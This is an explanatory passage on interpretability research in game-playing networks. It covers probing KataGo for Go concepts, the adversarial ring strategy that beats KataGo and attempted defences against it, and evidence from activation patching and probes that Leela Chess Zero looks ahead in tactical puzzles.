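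Tomlin and colleagues scored the probes by ROC AUC. This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. They reported the best layer for each word:

| Word | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
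| Fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | a repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | surrounded empty point | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from one with random weights. The patterns detected by rules scored far higher, averaging 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for the self-play network. Probes found these patterns mostly in early layers, while words from comments were easiest to predict in later layers. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that reviewers describe abstract features that simple rules do not capture.

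The probes predicted the word "atari" only moderately well, even though whether a group is in atari is a plain fact about the board. Reviewers often don't mention an atari because it is obvious, and they mention others that never happen in the game. This suggests that the probe has to predict whether a reviewer will find an atari worth mentioning. That depends on what matters for the next move, which may be why late layers, close to the network's output, predict the word best.

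Some of the high scores could also come from the stage of the game. Reviewers talk about pincers and fuseki when there are few stones on the board, so a probe could score well on these words by estimating the number of stones, without representing either idea. The control words don't rule this out, and one of them, "opponents", reached 0.85 and 0.89. Shuffling the comments among positions with similar numbers of stones would be a stricter control.

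Scores for the two networks correlated at 0.97 across words, although one had learned from human play and the other from self-play. The correlation partly reflects the words themselves, because both sets of probes used the same comments, and a word that reviewers use loosely will be hard to predict from any network. It therefore does not show on its own that both kinds of training lead to the same concepts.

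### A strategy that amateurs can see through

A network can beat every human player and still misjudge something that a beginner understands. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a weakness in KataGo by training an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

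The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this strategy, a second adversary learned to capture a large group that loops around and connects to itself. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, far more simulations than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

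One game shows how the strategy works. The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. From move 20 the adversary built a small group that looked dead. KataGo's stones formed a ring around it, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move at any time until move 189. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

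The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and on a public server it ranked at about the level of a beginner. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

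Search helps KataGo, but it doesn't always save the ring. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions where it had its last chance to save the ring, and it chose a losing move every time. Because the network guides the search, a confident error in the network can persist even after a great deal of search.

### What happens inside KataGo

To isolate the cause, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. They chose the change so that the best moves and the life or death of every group stay the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently. Unlike corrupting a position, breaking the ring leaves the correct answer unchanged, so any large change in the evaluation is a mistake.

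The activations for the two boards differed most clearly in a few channels at layer 26, across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a comparison between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions. When the ring was already broken in both boards, moving a stone did not have this effect.

These channels evidently respond to the ring, but the researchers did not patch them, so the comparison doesn't show that they cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues think the root cause may be in an earlier layer, because the networks with and without the extra training begin to differ before layer 26.

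In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network may count liberties by sending running totals along a group, since each point on the board can pass information only to its neighbours. A stone adds its own liberties to the total from the east and passes the result to the west, and the same happens in the other directions. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can come back to where it started, and the network then counts the same liberties again.

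Suppose a ring of 20 stones has five liberties, and a network counts them by passing a running total from stone to stone, one stone per convolution. The total reaches five after 20 convolutions and, because it goes around the ring again, ten after 40. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks of convolutions, enough for the total to go around at least twice. To avoid counting liberties twice, the network would have to track which ones each total already includes, which would take more of its capacity.

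Wu's own tests support the idea that the ring matters. When he cut the ring in a way that kept the inner group surrounded, the error disappeared. He saw the same misjudgement in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three other programs trained through self-play.

The network may be counting eyes, rather than liberties, more than once. According to Du, KataGo receives the number of liberties as part of its input. In a comment on Du's study, Wu advised researchers to look at eyes first. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes are almost always alive, whatever surrounds them. If the network counts one partial eye several times around the ring, it should rate the group as almost certainly safe. This would fit KataGo's confidence just before the capture.

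### Why an amateur's concept can be missing

A beginner learns that a group of any shape, including a ring, is captured when it loses its last liberty. KataGo's network learns whatever computation predicts moves and results well in the games it plays, without being given this rule. Several computations may make the same predictions in nearly all of those games.

Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A shortcut that fails only on rings is therefore barely penalized in training, and the correct method is harder to learn. Self-play does not fix the problem because the same network plays both sides and fails to recognize the threat from either one, so it does not learn to make that threat.

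Other failures fit this explanation. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a Go network that badly misjudged positions in a problem with two rare patterns, in which a player gives up several stones and then captures the stones that took them. The study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data. Language models have related trouble. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a model could recognise that a move gives atari on one board but not on a changed version of it. The model judged both boards correctly in only 14.6% of 1,000 pairs, and it was less accurate for larger groups.

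Strong play is therefore weak evidence that a network has a particular human concept. Probing on ordinary games would not reveal the fault either, because a probe for whether a group is alive could be right in 99.9% of positions and still miss the ones where the network's concept differs from the human one. Researchers can find the difference only if they know which unusual positions to try, and here an adversary found them before any expert did.

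### Attempts at repair

If rarity is the main cause, training on rings should help. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new version with 1,600 simulations per move. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations, still by attacking rings but in a slightly different way.

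Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any two points can exchange information directly. The table shows how often a newly trained ring attack beat each defence with 65,536 simulations per move. The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research.

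| Defence | Games lost to a new ring attack |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The percentages are not directly comparable across defences because the attackers trained for different amounts of time. The May 2024 network was stronger than the December one but lost more often, to a newer adversary.

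Each defence worked well against attacks the network had already faced. New attacks used rings of a different size or with a different group inside. A human defends against all of these in much the same way, but the networks seem to have learned each variety separately. One new adversary also found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

The vision transformer tests part of Wu's explanation. If the fault came only from passing information between neighbouring points, a network without that restriction should avoid it. Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer still had the fault. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it when the transformer used 512 simulations per move. They conclude that convolution is not the cause and that self-play is a likely cause. A transformer could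 still learn to add up liberties or eyes in a way that fails on rings, so the result does not rule out double counting.

Ju and colleagues report better results for their network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The original adversary beat it in 23.9% of 720 games, compared with 70.4% against the purely convolutional network. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues' defences also looked strong until new adversaries were trained against them. The mixed network also still predicts poorly who will own the stones in a ring, although its mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07. If this is an average over the stones in the ring, a network that always predicted "undecided" would have a slightly lower error of 1.

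No published study appears to have confirmed double counting inside a network. Wang and colleagues' paired positions would allow a direct test. A researcher could record the activations in the suspect channels on the board with a broken ring, then patch them into KataGo's run on the board with the complete ring. If KataGo then judged the group correctly, those channels would contain the error, and the researcher could check whether their values grow as the total is passed around the ring.

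## Choosing chess puzzles that require calculation

KataGo's weakness with rings stayed hidden until someone tried unusual positions. Look-ahead is also hard to detect in ordinary play, because in most chess positions a player can find a good move by habit, such as recapturing a piece or moving a rook to an open file. A network that had learned only such habits would often choose the same moves as one that calculated. Jenner and colleagues therefore tested Leela on puzzles that require calculation, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

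Positions with a surprising and clearly best move are rare. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) used Stockfish to check a million positions from Lichess games and found that one move was far better than all the others in 4.32% of them. They also compared short and long engine searches to find moves that look bad at first but turn out to be strong. Only 0.03% of the positions passed both tests.

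### What a useful puzzle needs

A puzzle for testing look-ahead should have only one winning move. If several moves win, the network may choose any of them, and the researcher has no single line to look for inside it. The researcher also needs to know how the game continues. For example, testing whether Leela stores information about the rook's move to h4 requires knowing in advance that this move is part of the winning line.

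The winning move should have no shallow cue, meaning a feature of the current board that makes the move look good without calculation. A puzzle won by taking an undefended queen is therefore unsuitable, but one won by moving a knight to where a pawn can take it is suitable, because the move looks bad until one sees the mate that follows. The network must also solve the puzzle, because if it answers wrongly, it is unclear which of the many losing lines it might have considered.

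Lichess publishes a collection of chess puzzles, which contained 6,057,356 puzzles as of July 2026. Each comes with a winning line, called the principal variation, and any other move by the player along that line would make the position considerably worse. Lichess made the puzzles by going through 600 million games that already had computer analysis and re-examining the interesting positions with Stockfish, which took more than 100 years of processor time.

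Lichess makes an exception for mate in one, where it accepts any move that gives mate, so a line that ends in mate may have more than one correct last move. This probably matters little. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for puzzles in which the opponent takes the first piece moved and the player then has two different mates, and found ten.

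### Filtering with a weak network

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variations have at least three moves. They ran two networks on the positions in each line. One was the version of Leela they wanted to study, which has 109 million parameters. The other was Little Demon 2, a much weaker convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer. They discarded a puzzle in any of these cases:

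- Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves.
- Leela gave less than 50% probability to any of the player's moves.
- Little Demon 2 gave less than 50% probability to the opponent's reply on the 2nd move.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. Most of the others were too easy, because Little Demon 2 could solve them.

The knight sacrifice on g6 shows how the filters work. The networks receive three separate board positions, one before each move. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

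| Board | Correct move | Little Demon 2 | Leela | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Knight to g6 | 3% | 85% | Little Demon 2 at most 10%, Leela at least 50% |
| After the knight move | Pawn takes knight | 96% | not used | Little Demon 2 at least 50% |
| After the capture | Rook to h4, mate | 8% | 97% | Little Demon 2 at most 10%, Leela at least 50% |

This puzzle passes, but it would fail if Little Demon 2 gave the knight move a probability of 15%, even if that network rated another move higher. It would also fail if Leela gave the knight move 45%, even if no other move had a higher probability.

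Leela assigns 97% to the rook move on a board where the pawn has already taken the knight. This shows that Leela finds the mate when it is one move away, but not that it foresaw the mate from the puzzle's starting position. The later experiments have to test whether it did.

The published rule covers every move the player has to find, so even the mate in one in the last row has a probability of only 8%. Cruz, who reused the puzzles, describes a different rule, in which Little Demon 2 gave less than 5% to the 1st move and more than 70% to the reply, with no condition on the 3rd. Under this rule, the mate could be obvious once it is available, and all the difficulty would lie in seeing it from the start. This would suit a test of look-ahead at least as well.

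Jenner and colleagues chose their thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to their experimental results. However, early results influenced their decision to use a weak network. In a LessWrong post about the study, they recall that ordinary tactics puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, probably because many of the puzzles were "not tactical enough". The results became cleaner once they removed the puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. They also had the impression that the mechanisms they found were much less common in random positions. Both observations fit the idea that Leela looks ahead mainly when simpler cues fail. They also mean that the size of an effect in these 22,500 puzzles can't be used to estimate its size in a normal game.

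### Generating corrupted positions

Activation patching needs a corrupted position for every puzzle. When the researchers used another position from their data, the two boards differed in so many ways that many parts of the network seemed important. They got much more useful results by making small edits to the puzzle by hand, so that the best move became bad for a reason that wasn't obvious. They then automated the editing with Little Demon 2.

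Their program makes every position that differs from the original by one of three changes:

- adding a pawn of either colour on an empty square;
- removing a pawn;
- moving any piece other than a pawn to an empty square.

After the program discards illegal positions, a few hundred candidates usually remain, and it applies three thresholds to them. One requires Leela's probability for the original best move to fall below 10%, since patching is informative only if that move has become bad.

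Little Demon 2's log odds for the same move must not fall by more than 0.2. A larger fall suggests that the move has become bad for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn now attacking the square where the piece lands.

The position must also not become much better for the player. The program rejects a candidate if Leela's probability of winning minus its probability of losing rises by more than 0.1. For example, putting the enemy queen where the player can take it would lower the probability of the knight sacrifice, but only because taking the queen is even better.

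Several candidates may pass. The program picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities least, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where P and Q are the network's probabilities for each move on the original and the changed board. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

In the knight puzzle, an extra pawn on h6 blocks the rook's path to the king. Suppose Leela's probability for the knight move drops from 85% to 4%, while Little Demon 2's drops only from 3% to 2.8%. The weak network's log odds have fallen by about 0.07, so the candidate passes. A drop to below about 2.5% would have ruled it out.

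The pawn on h6 doesn't affect the knight's landing square but prevents the mate two moves later. Many changes that a weak network overlooks probably work like this. The selection therefore favours corruptions that spoil the continuation, so we should expect information about later moves to matter when researchers patch activations from such boards. But the selection doesn't determine where Leela stores that information, so the experiments still need to test whether it is on the target square of the 3rd move.

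The researchers also had to alter Leela slightly, fine-tuning it to behave the same way without seeing earlier positions. The original network receives those positions along with the current one, so an edited board would need an invented history to match. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original, and the attention heads they had already examined seemed to work as before. Strictly speaking, their findings are about the fine-tuned network.

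### What the selection hides or exaggerates

Because the filter keeps only puzzles that Leela solves, it excludes cases where look-ahead fails. Suppose Leela calculated in 1,000 hard puzzles, found the right line in 600 and misjudged the position in 400. Only the 600 could enter the set, so calculation would seem to work every time. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied the same criteria to puzzles that Leela solves in an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output. It found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. The filter therefore excludes a substantial group in which look-ahead may still occur.

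Requiring an obvious reply makes later moves easier to predict, both for Leela and for a probe. If an opponent has three equally good replies and each needs a different answer, even a perfect predictor can name the 3rd move only a third of the time, whereas in a forced line it can be right every time. The researchers needed this property because they could not otherwise have expected a probe to find the 3rd move. But a probe that succeeds on these puzzles would do worse in positions with several good replies, even if Leela looked ahead equally well there. A forced sequence is also easier to memorise as a single pattern, because the same moves follow whenever the pieces stand in the same way.

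The filter also strongly favours sacrifices. In the knight puzzle, the first two moves both land on g6, because the pawn takes the knight there. The first two moves share a target square in 47% of the original puzzles but in 83% of the filtered ones. These figures imply that the filter kept about 4.4% of the puzzles with a shared square and only 0.8% of the rest. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices are harder for the weak network. This makes sense, since giving up a piece with no visible return is usually a mistake, and a small network may have learned little more than that. A shared square is only a rough sign of a sacrifice, because it also occurs in ordinary exchanges, where one side captures and the other recaptures.

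Patching results are harder to interpret when the first two moves land on the same square. If replacing the activations on g6 changes Leela's choice, those activations may have held information about the knight's arrival, the pawn's capture or both. About 3,800 of the filtered puzzles have different squares for the first two moves, enough for a separate analysis. The effects that Jenner and colleagues found are generally weaker in those puzzles. An average over all 22,500 therefore mostly describes how Leela handles tactics in which the first two moves share a square.

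### Hard for a small network

A puzzle that Little Demon 2 fails may not require calculation. Leela has far more parameters, so it can store many more patterns, including rare ones and their exceptions. One chess player commented on Jenner and colleagues' post that they would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game. They knew the pattern, in which Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file.

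A network could learn both this pattern and when it fails. A black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate, and a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that had memorised these conditions would solve the puzzle and reject the corrupted positions. It would also need information about h4 to choose the first move. The filter makes look-ahead more likely by removing the simplest patterns, but it cannot remove patterns that only a large network can store.

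Little Demon 2 could also fail for reasons unrelated to patterns or calculation. It is convolutional, so it connects distant squares more slowly than Leela. Some puzzles may have passed the filter only because the important pieces stand far apart.

A better comparison might be a transformer with about as many parameters as Leela but only two or three very wide layers. It could store many patterns but would have few layers in which to compute one move after another. Puzzles that Leela solved and this network failed would be more likely to require calculation, although a large gap in playing strength could still have other causes.

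### Human ratings and engine depth

Lichess also gives every puzzle a difficulty rating based on human play. It treats each attempt as a rated game between the player and the puzzle, so a puzzle's rating rises when players fail to solve it. Jenner and colleagues considered using these ratings but preferred a weak network because it measures difficulty for networks more directly and avoids human peculiarities. A weak network can also be used in fields without human ratings.

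Human ratings predict which puzzles are hard for Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tested the network on 10,000 Lichess puzzles and found that it solved fewer of them as the rating increased. This was true of both its final output and the moves favoured by each earlier layer. Filtering by rating would therefore probably produce a set that is also hard for Leela, though perhaps for different reasons.

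A rating describes a whole puzzle, while a network gives a probability for each move. A puzzle may have a high rating because the last move is hard to see even when it is available, rather than because it is hard to find two turns earlier. A network can also assess positions that nobody has played, which is necessary for generating corrupted positions because the program makes hundreds of altered boards from each puzzle.

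Ratings have the advantage of combining many attempts by different people, whereas a single network may find or miss a move by accident. Tang and colleagues give the example of a mate-in-one puzzle rated 1500. Among the first Maia networks, the one for 1100-rated players found the mate and the one for 1700-rated players missed it. Requiring several weak networks to fail would make the filter less dependent on such accidents.

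Some evidence suggests that people tend to be surprised by moves that weak networks rate poorly. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise moves that players consider brilliant, partly from the evaluations of a Maia network. Artificially lowering Maia's estimate of the winning chances after a move raised the classifier's brilliance score by 0.026 on average. The effect is statistically reliable but small, and a move can seem brilliant for reasons other than difficulty.

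Feng and colleagues use a measure closer to the ordinary meaning of calculation. Its main component is the depth at which Stockfish first settles on the winning move. In their sample of Lichess puzzles, 2.14% had a unique solution and a high score on this measure. Jenner and colleagues kept a similar share, 2.5%, but the two methods may select different puzzles. The measure also slightly penalises solutions that capture material, so it may favour sacrifices too.

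Engine depth can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. When Feng and colleagues trained a network to generate puzzles with high scores, some of its positions were hard for the engine only because the defender could give a series of meaningless checks, which made the search longer without making the idea any deeper. Choosing only puzzles that are hard for a weak network, for human solvers and for a shallow search would be safer, but would leave a smaller set.

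### Easy and quiet positions for comparison

The 22,500 puzzles contain no comparison group. If the target square of the 3rd move is important in them, the researchers still need to know how important it is when no calculation is necessary. A piece's likely destinations may be important in every position, for instance because Leela generally represents which squares a rook can reach.

It would help to pair each hard puzzle with an easy one, meaning one where Little Demon 2 also finds the player's moves. The two should have lines of the same length, the same types of piece moving, and the same pattern of target squares, so that sacrifices are equally common in both groups. Leela should also give the correct move about the same probability in both, because the effects of patching depend partly on that starting probability.

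If patching the 3rd target square had a large effect in the hard puzzles and a small one in the easy puzzles, Leela would seem to rely on later moves when simpler cues are not enough. Equal effects would be harder to interpret, because Leela might always look ahead, or the square might matter for a reason unrelated to looking ahead. The corrupted positions would also need to be matched between the hard and easy puzzles, since Little Demon 2 may fail to detect a change in a hard puzzle that it would detect in an easy one.

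Quiet positions would let a researcher separate difficulty from forcing play. *Open sourced positional puzzles*, a post on Lichess, offers 2,200 positions whose best moves are positional rather than tactical, sorted by theme and difficulty. Some are presumably hard for people even though they contain no sacrifice or mating attack. But the opponent often has several reasonable replies, so the third move is uncertain. A researcher could take the line an engine ranks highest and compare its target squares with other squares the same piece could reach.

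False sacrifices would be even more useful for separating calculation from patterns. In these positions, the knight can go to g6 as before, but an unusual detail elsewhere on the board prevents the mate. The existing corrupted positions aren't a fair test because the program kept only those in which Leela had lowered the sacrifice's probability below 10%, which excludes the cases where Leela still favored it. A fair test would use Stockfish to find changes that refute the sacrifice, keep all of them, and count how often Leela still plays it. If Leela relied on stored patterns, it should make this mistake more often when the refutation is rare in its training games.

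## Evidence that Leela Chess Zero looks ahead

A chess player might explain the knight sacrifice by saying, "If my knight goes to g6, the pawn has to take it, and then my rook mates on h4." The player chooses the first move because of the third. Jenner and colleagues investigated whether Leela's network similarly takes its own next turn into account when selecting the current move.

The researchers count it as look-ahead if the network represents a specific move it will probably make later and uses that to choose its current move. Jenner told Filan in *38.3*, a podcast interview, that they would have liked to find a clear search tree inside the network but settled for this broader definition.

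### Where a future move might be stored

Jenner and colleagues first considered probing the network for future positions. This is difficult because the result depends on how the researcher turns a future board into numbers, and because several future positions may be plausible at once. The network might represent only the most likely position, a probability for each, or a different position for each possible first move.

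Leela scores a move from the two squares it involves, so the researchers guessed that earlier layers also store future moves on their squares. They could therefore look for the puzzle's rook move on d4 and h4.

If Leela looks ahead, changing the activations at h4 should make the knight move much less likely. Without lookahead, there would be no obvious reason for the choice to depend on an empty square where the knight never goes.

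A negative result would have been weak evidence against look-ahead, because the network might store future moves in some other way, such as spread across the whole board. A positive result supports both the idea that Leela looks ahead and the guess about where it stores those moves.

### Patching the rook's square

In each of the 22,500 filtered puzzles, the researchers patched each square in each layer separately. In the corrupted position for the knight puzzle, the extra pawn on h6 prevents the mate.

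The most important square changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is h6, because the extra pawn there is the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers it is g6, because Leela computes the knight move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, which, unlike the other two results, does not follow from the network's design.

The averages over all puzzles follow the same order. In layer 10 (the layers are numbered from 0 to 14), patching the target square of the 3rd move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues also took the strongest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and these maximum effects averaged 0.55. The comparison is demanding because the solution fixes the 3rd move's target square in advance,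 whereas the other square is chosen in each puzzle for having the largest effect.

A fall of 1.88 in log odds divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.6. If the correct move starts at 50%, its odds fall from 1 to about 0.15 and its probability to 13%. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts:

| Probability before patching | After a fall of 1.88 | After a fall of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
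| 50% | 13% | 37% |
| 70% | 26% | 57% |
| 90% | 58% | 84% |
| 99% | 94% | 98% |

Results for individual puzzles vary widely around the average. Jenner told Filan that small interventions like this often lower a probability of 50% or 60% to about 10%, but have no effect in some puzzles. The researchers looked at some of these exceptions and thought they could explain many of them, though Jenner conceded that this should perhaps not convince readers.

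The effect at h4 is not enough to show that Leela plans to move a rook there. The pawn on h6 stands between h4 and Black's king, so the replaced activations may only record that a piece on h4 would not attack the king. But whether a piece on h4 would attack the king matters to the knight move only if a piece is going there, so the network must somehow connect h4 with the knight move. It could do this by calculating the line or by using a memorised pattern.

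A competing move may also complicate the result. White can push a pawn to h4 immediately, and Leela computes that move's score partly from the h4 square. If patching h4 raised the pawn move's score, the log odds of the knight move would fall even if the knight move's score stayed the same.

### The knight puzzle layer by layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines how the original version of Leela processes the same puzzle. To find out which move each layer favours, it feeds that layer's activations into the policy output as if the later layers added nothing.

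| After layer | Knight to g6 | Rook to c4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| 9 | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 35.3% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 13 | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| 14 (final output) | 70.7% | 0.2% |

The rook move to c4 is a natural first idea because it attacks Black's queen. The knight move becomes the most probable after layer 9, and its probability then rises from 16% to 53% in layers 11 and 12. On average across the puzzles, the most important information also shifts from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's in these layers. The match is suggestive, but it comes from a single puzzle, and the probabilities for the intermediate layers describe a network cut short rather than the full network that plays.

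### A single attention weight

If the network stores information about the rook move on h4, that information has to reach g6 to affect the knight move. Attention heads can carry it there. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares.

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. Patching L12H12 (layer 12, head 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. Vasil Georgiev, one of the researchers, had noticed this head and guessed that it carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the attention weight for that pair of squares is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights.

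The researchers say this moves information "backward in time", from a later move in the line to an earlier one. This all happens in a single pass through the network.

They tested the guess by setting only that weight to zero, which in the knight puzzle stops information from moving from h4 to g6 through this head. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Leela has about 1.5 million attention weights, and this experiment changes only one. Setting all 4,095 of the head's other weights to zero had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the head cannot explain the result.

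However, the effect was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, so L12H12 cannot be the only route. The knight puzzle also suggests other routes, since the knight move was already the network's top choice before layer 12.

### Heads that follow the pieces

A player considering the rook move to h4 also has to see what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that carry information from the third move's target square to other squares.

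The researchers inspected attention weights in random positions and found 22 heads that mainly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow the bishop's moves and 29 that follow the rook's. Together these are about a fifth of the network's 360 heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. The researchers saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces and suspect that Leela handles queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads. The network does not have to learn all this geometry from games, because its input already lists which squares some piece could reach from each square in one move.

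For each puzzle, the researchers blocked information from flowing from the 3rd move's target square to other squares in the heads that match the moving piece. If a rook moves to h4, for example, they cut the links from h4 in all 29 rook heads, except the link to the square the rook comes from. They kept that link so that the network could still evaluate the move itself but not its consequences.

The experiment used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, in which the 3rd move still has consequences to work out. That excludes the knight puzzle, where the 3rd move is mate. In 60% of these puzzles, cutting the links lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Cutting the same square's links in the heads for other pieces, or cutting the links from a random square, had little effect.

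The 60% figure is not comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because cutting one square's links in all the rook heads removes about 1,800 weights. Of the two controls, the one with other pieces' heads is more informative because it involves the same square. It suggests that Leela relies on what this type of piece would do from that square.

But the network might routinely compute what a rook would attack from every square it can reach, whether or not the rook is likely to move there. A stronger control would cut the links from another square that the rook could reach but does not move to in the solution. Jenner and colleagues also think these heads probably have many simpler uses unrelated to look-ahead.

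The interventions affect Leela's prediction of the game's result as well as its choice of move. The value network shares all 15 layers with the policy network, and the researchers found similar effects when they measured the log odds of winning instead. Disabling L12H12 lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49. Leela does not predict the game's result by comparing the scores of moves, so these findings make it less likely that the patching effect at h4 comes mainly from competing moves.

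### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

The researchers also trained a probe to name the target square of the 3rd move. The probe receives the target square of the 1st move, which it can take from Leela's own output, and gives every square y on the board a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t1) + c.

Here h_t1 is the list of 768 activations on the first move's target square t1, h_y is the list on square y, and c is a constant. The probe learns the matrices U and V, which each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two short lists number by number and adding the products. In the knight puzzle, the probe should score highest when it compares g6 with h4.

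The probe then turns the 64 scores into probabilities,

P(t3 = y | t1) = e^score(y) / Σ e^score(x),

where t3 is the target square of the 3rd move and the sum runs over all 64 squares x. A probe of this kind is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two lists of activations. L12H12 computes its attention weights in much the same way, which gave the researchers the idea. A second probe of the same form starts from the 3rd move's target square and predicts which square the piece comes from.

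Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The first probe, applied after layer 12, predicted the correct target square in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. A random guess among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later obtained about 90% on a similar set of solved puzzles.

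The comparison with the random network shows that the probe's accuracy does not come only from what the probe itself learns, but a random network is a weak baseline. A trained network might represent which squares a rook can reach with check, for instance, and the probe could learn to pick the right one. The probe is also given the first move, and a good player who knows that the knight goes to g6 could often guess the rest. A trained but much weaker network would be a better baseline, since it would have learned ordinary facts about the board without being able to solve the puzzles.

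Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but random changes can do similar harm. The researchers have no experiment in which adding a direction from the probe makes Leela choose a particular different move. That would be a more specific effect, comparable to Karvonen's edit that made a language model play as if a piece were no longer on the board.

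### When the first two moves land on different squares

The effects are generally much weaker in the 17% of puzzles whose first two moves have different target squares, although most of them follow the same pattern.

L12H12 is the exception. In these puzzles, where the first two moves have different target squares, removing the single weight between the 3rd and 1st target squares has less effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. Removing that one weight has the larger effect only when the first two moves share a target square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function when they don't.

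The overlap also makes it unclear whether the head sends its information to the 1st move's square or the 2nd move's. In the puzzles where these squares differ, the researchers removed the weight between the 3rd and 2nd target squares. This had even less effect than removing the weight between the 3rd and 1st, so the head probably sends its information to the 1st move's square.

Cruz divided the puzzles with exactly three moves more finely and again patched one head at a time:

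| Target squares | Heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd the same, 3rd different | L12H12, which lowers the log odds by 0.73 |
| All three the same | Two heads in layer 11 |
| 2nd and 3rd the same, 1st different | None |
| All three different | None |

Cruz also found that L12H12 is more important when the line ends in mate. The knight puzzle has a shared target square and ends in mate, so it is the type of puzzle where the evidence is clearest.

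Leela's mechanisms seem to be more specialised than those of a person, who can calculate "I go there, they reply, I go here" in the same way whichever squares are involved. Alternatively, the network may look ahead in the other puzzles too but spread the computation over many heads, so patching one head at a time would reveal little.

### The opponent's missing reply

In the player's explanation, Black's capture is essential because the rook can give mate only after the pawn has left the h-file. But patching gives no evidence that Leela uses this 2nd move. When no other move in the line shares its target square, that square has no special importance. Cruz found the same for the opponent's later reply in longer lines.

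Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, so the network may not need to store much about it. Suppressing the reply also need not make the first move look worse. If the activations no longer contained the pawn's capture, for example, the knight would seem to reach g6 safely.

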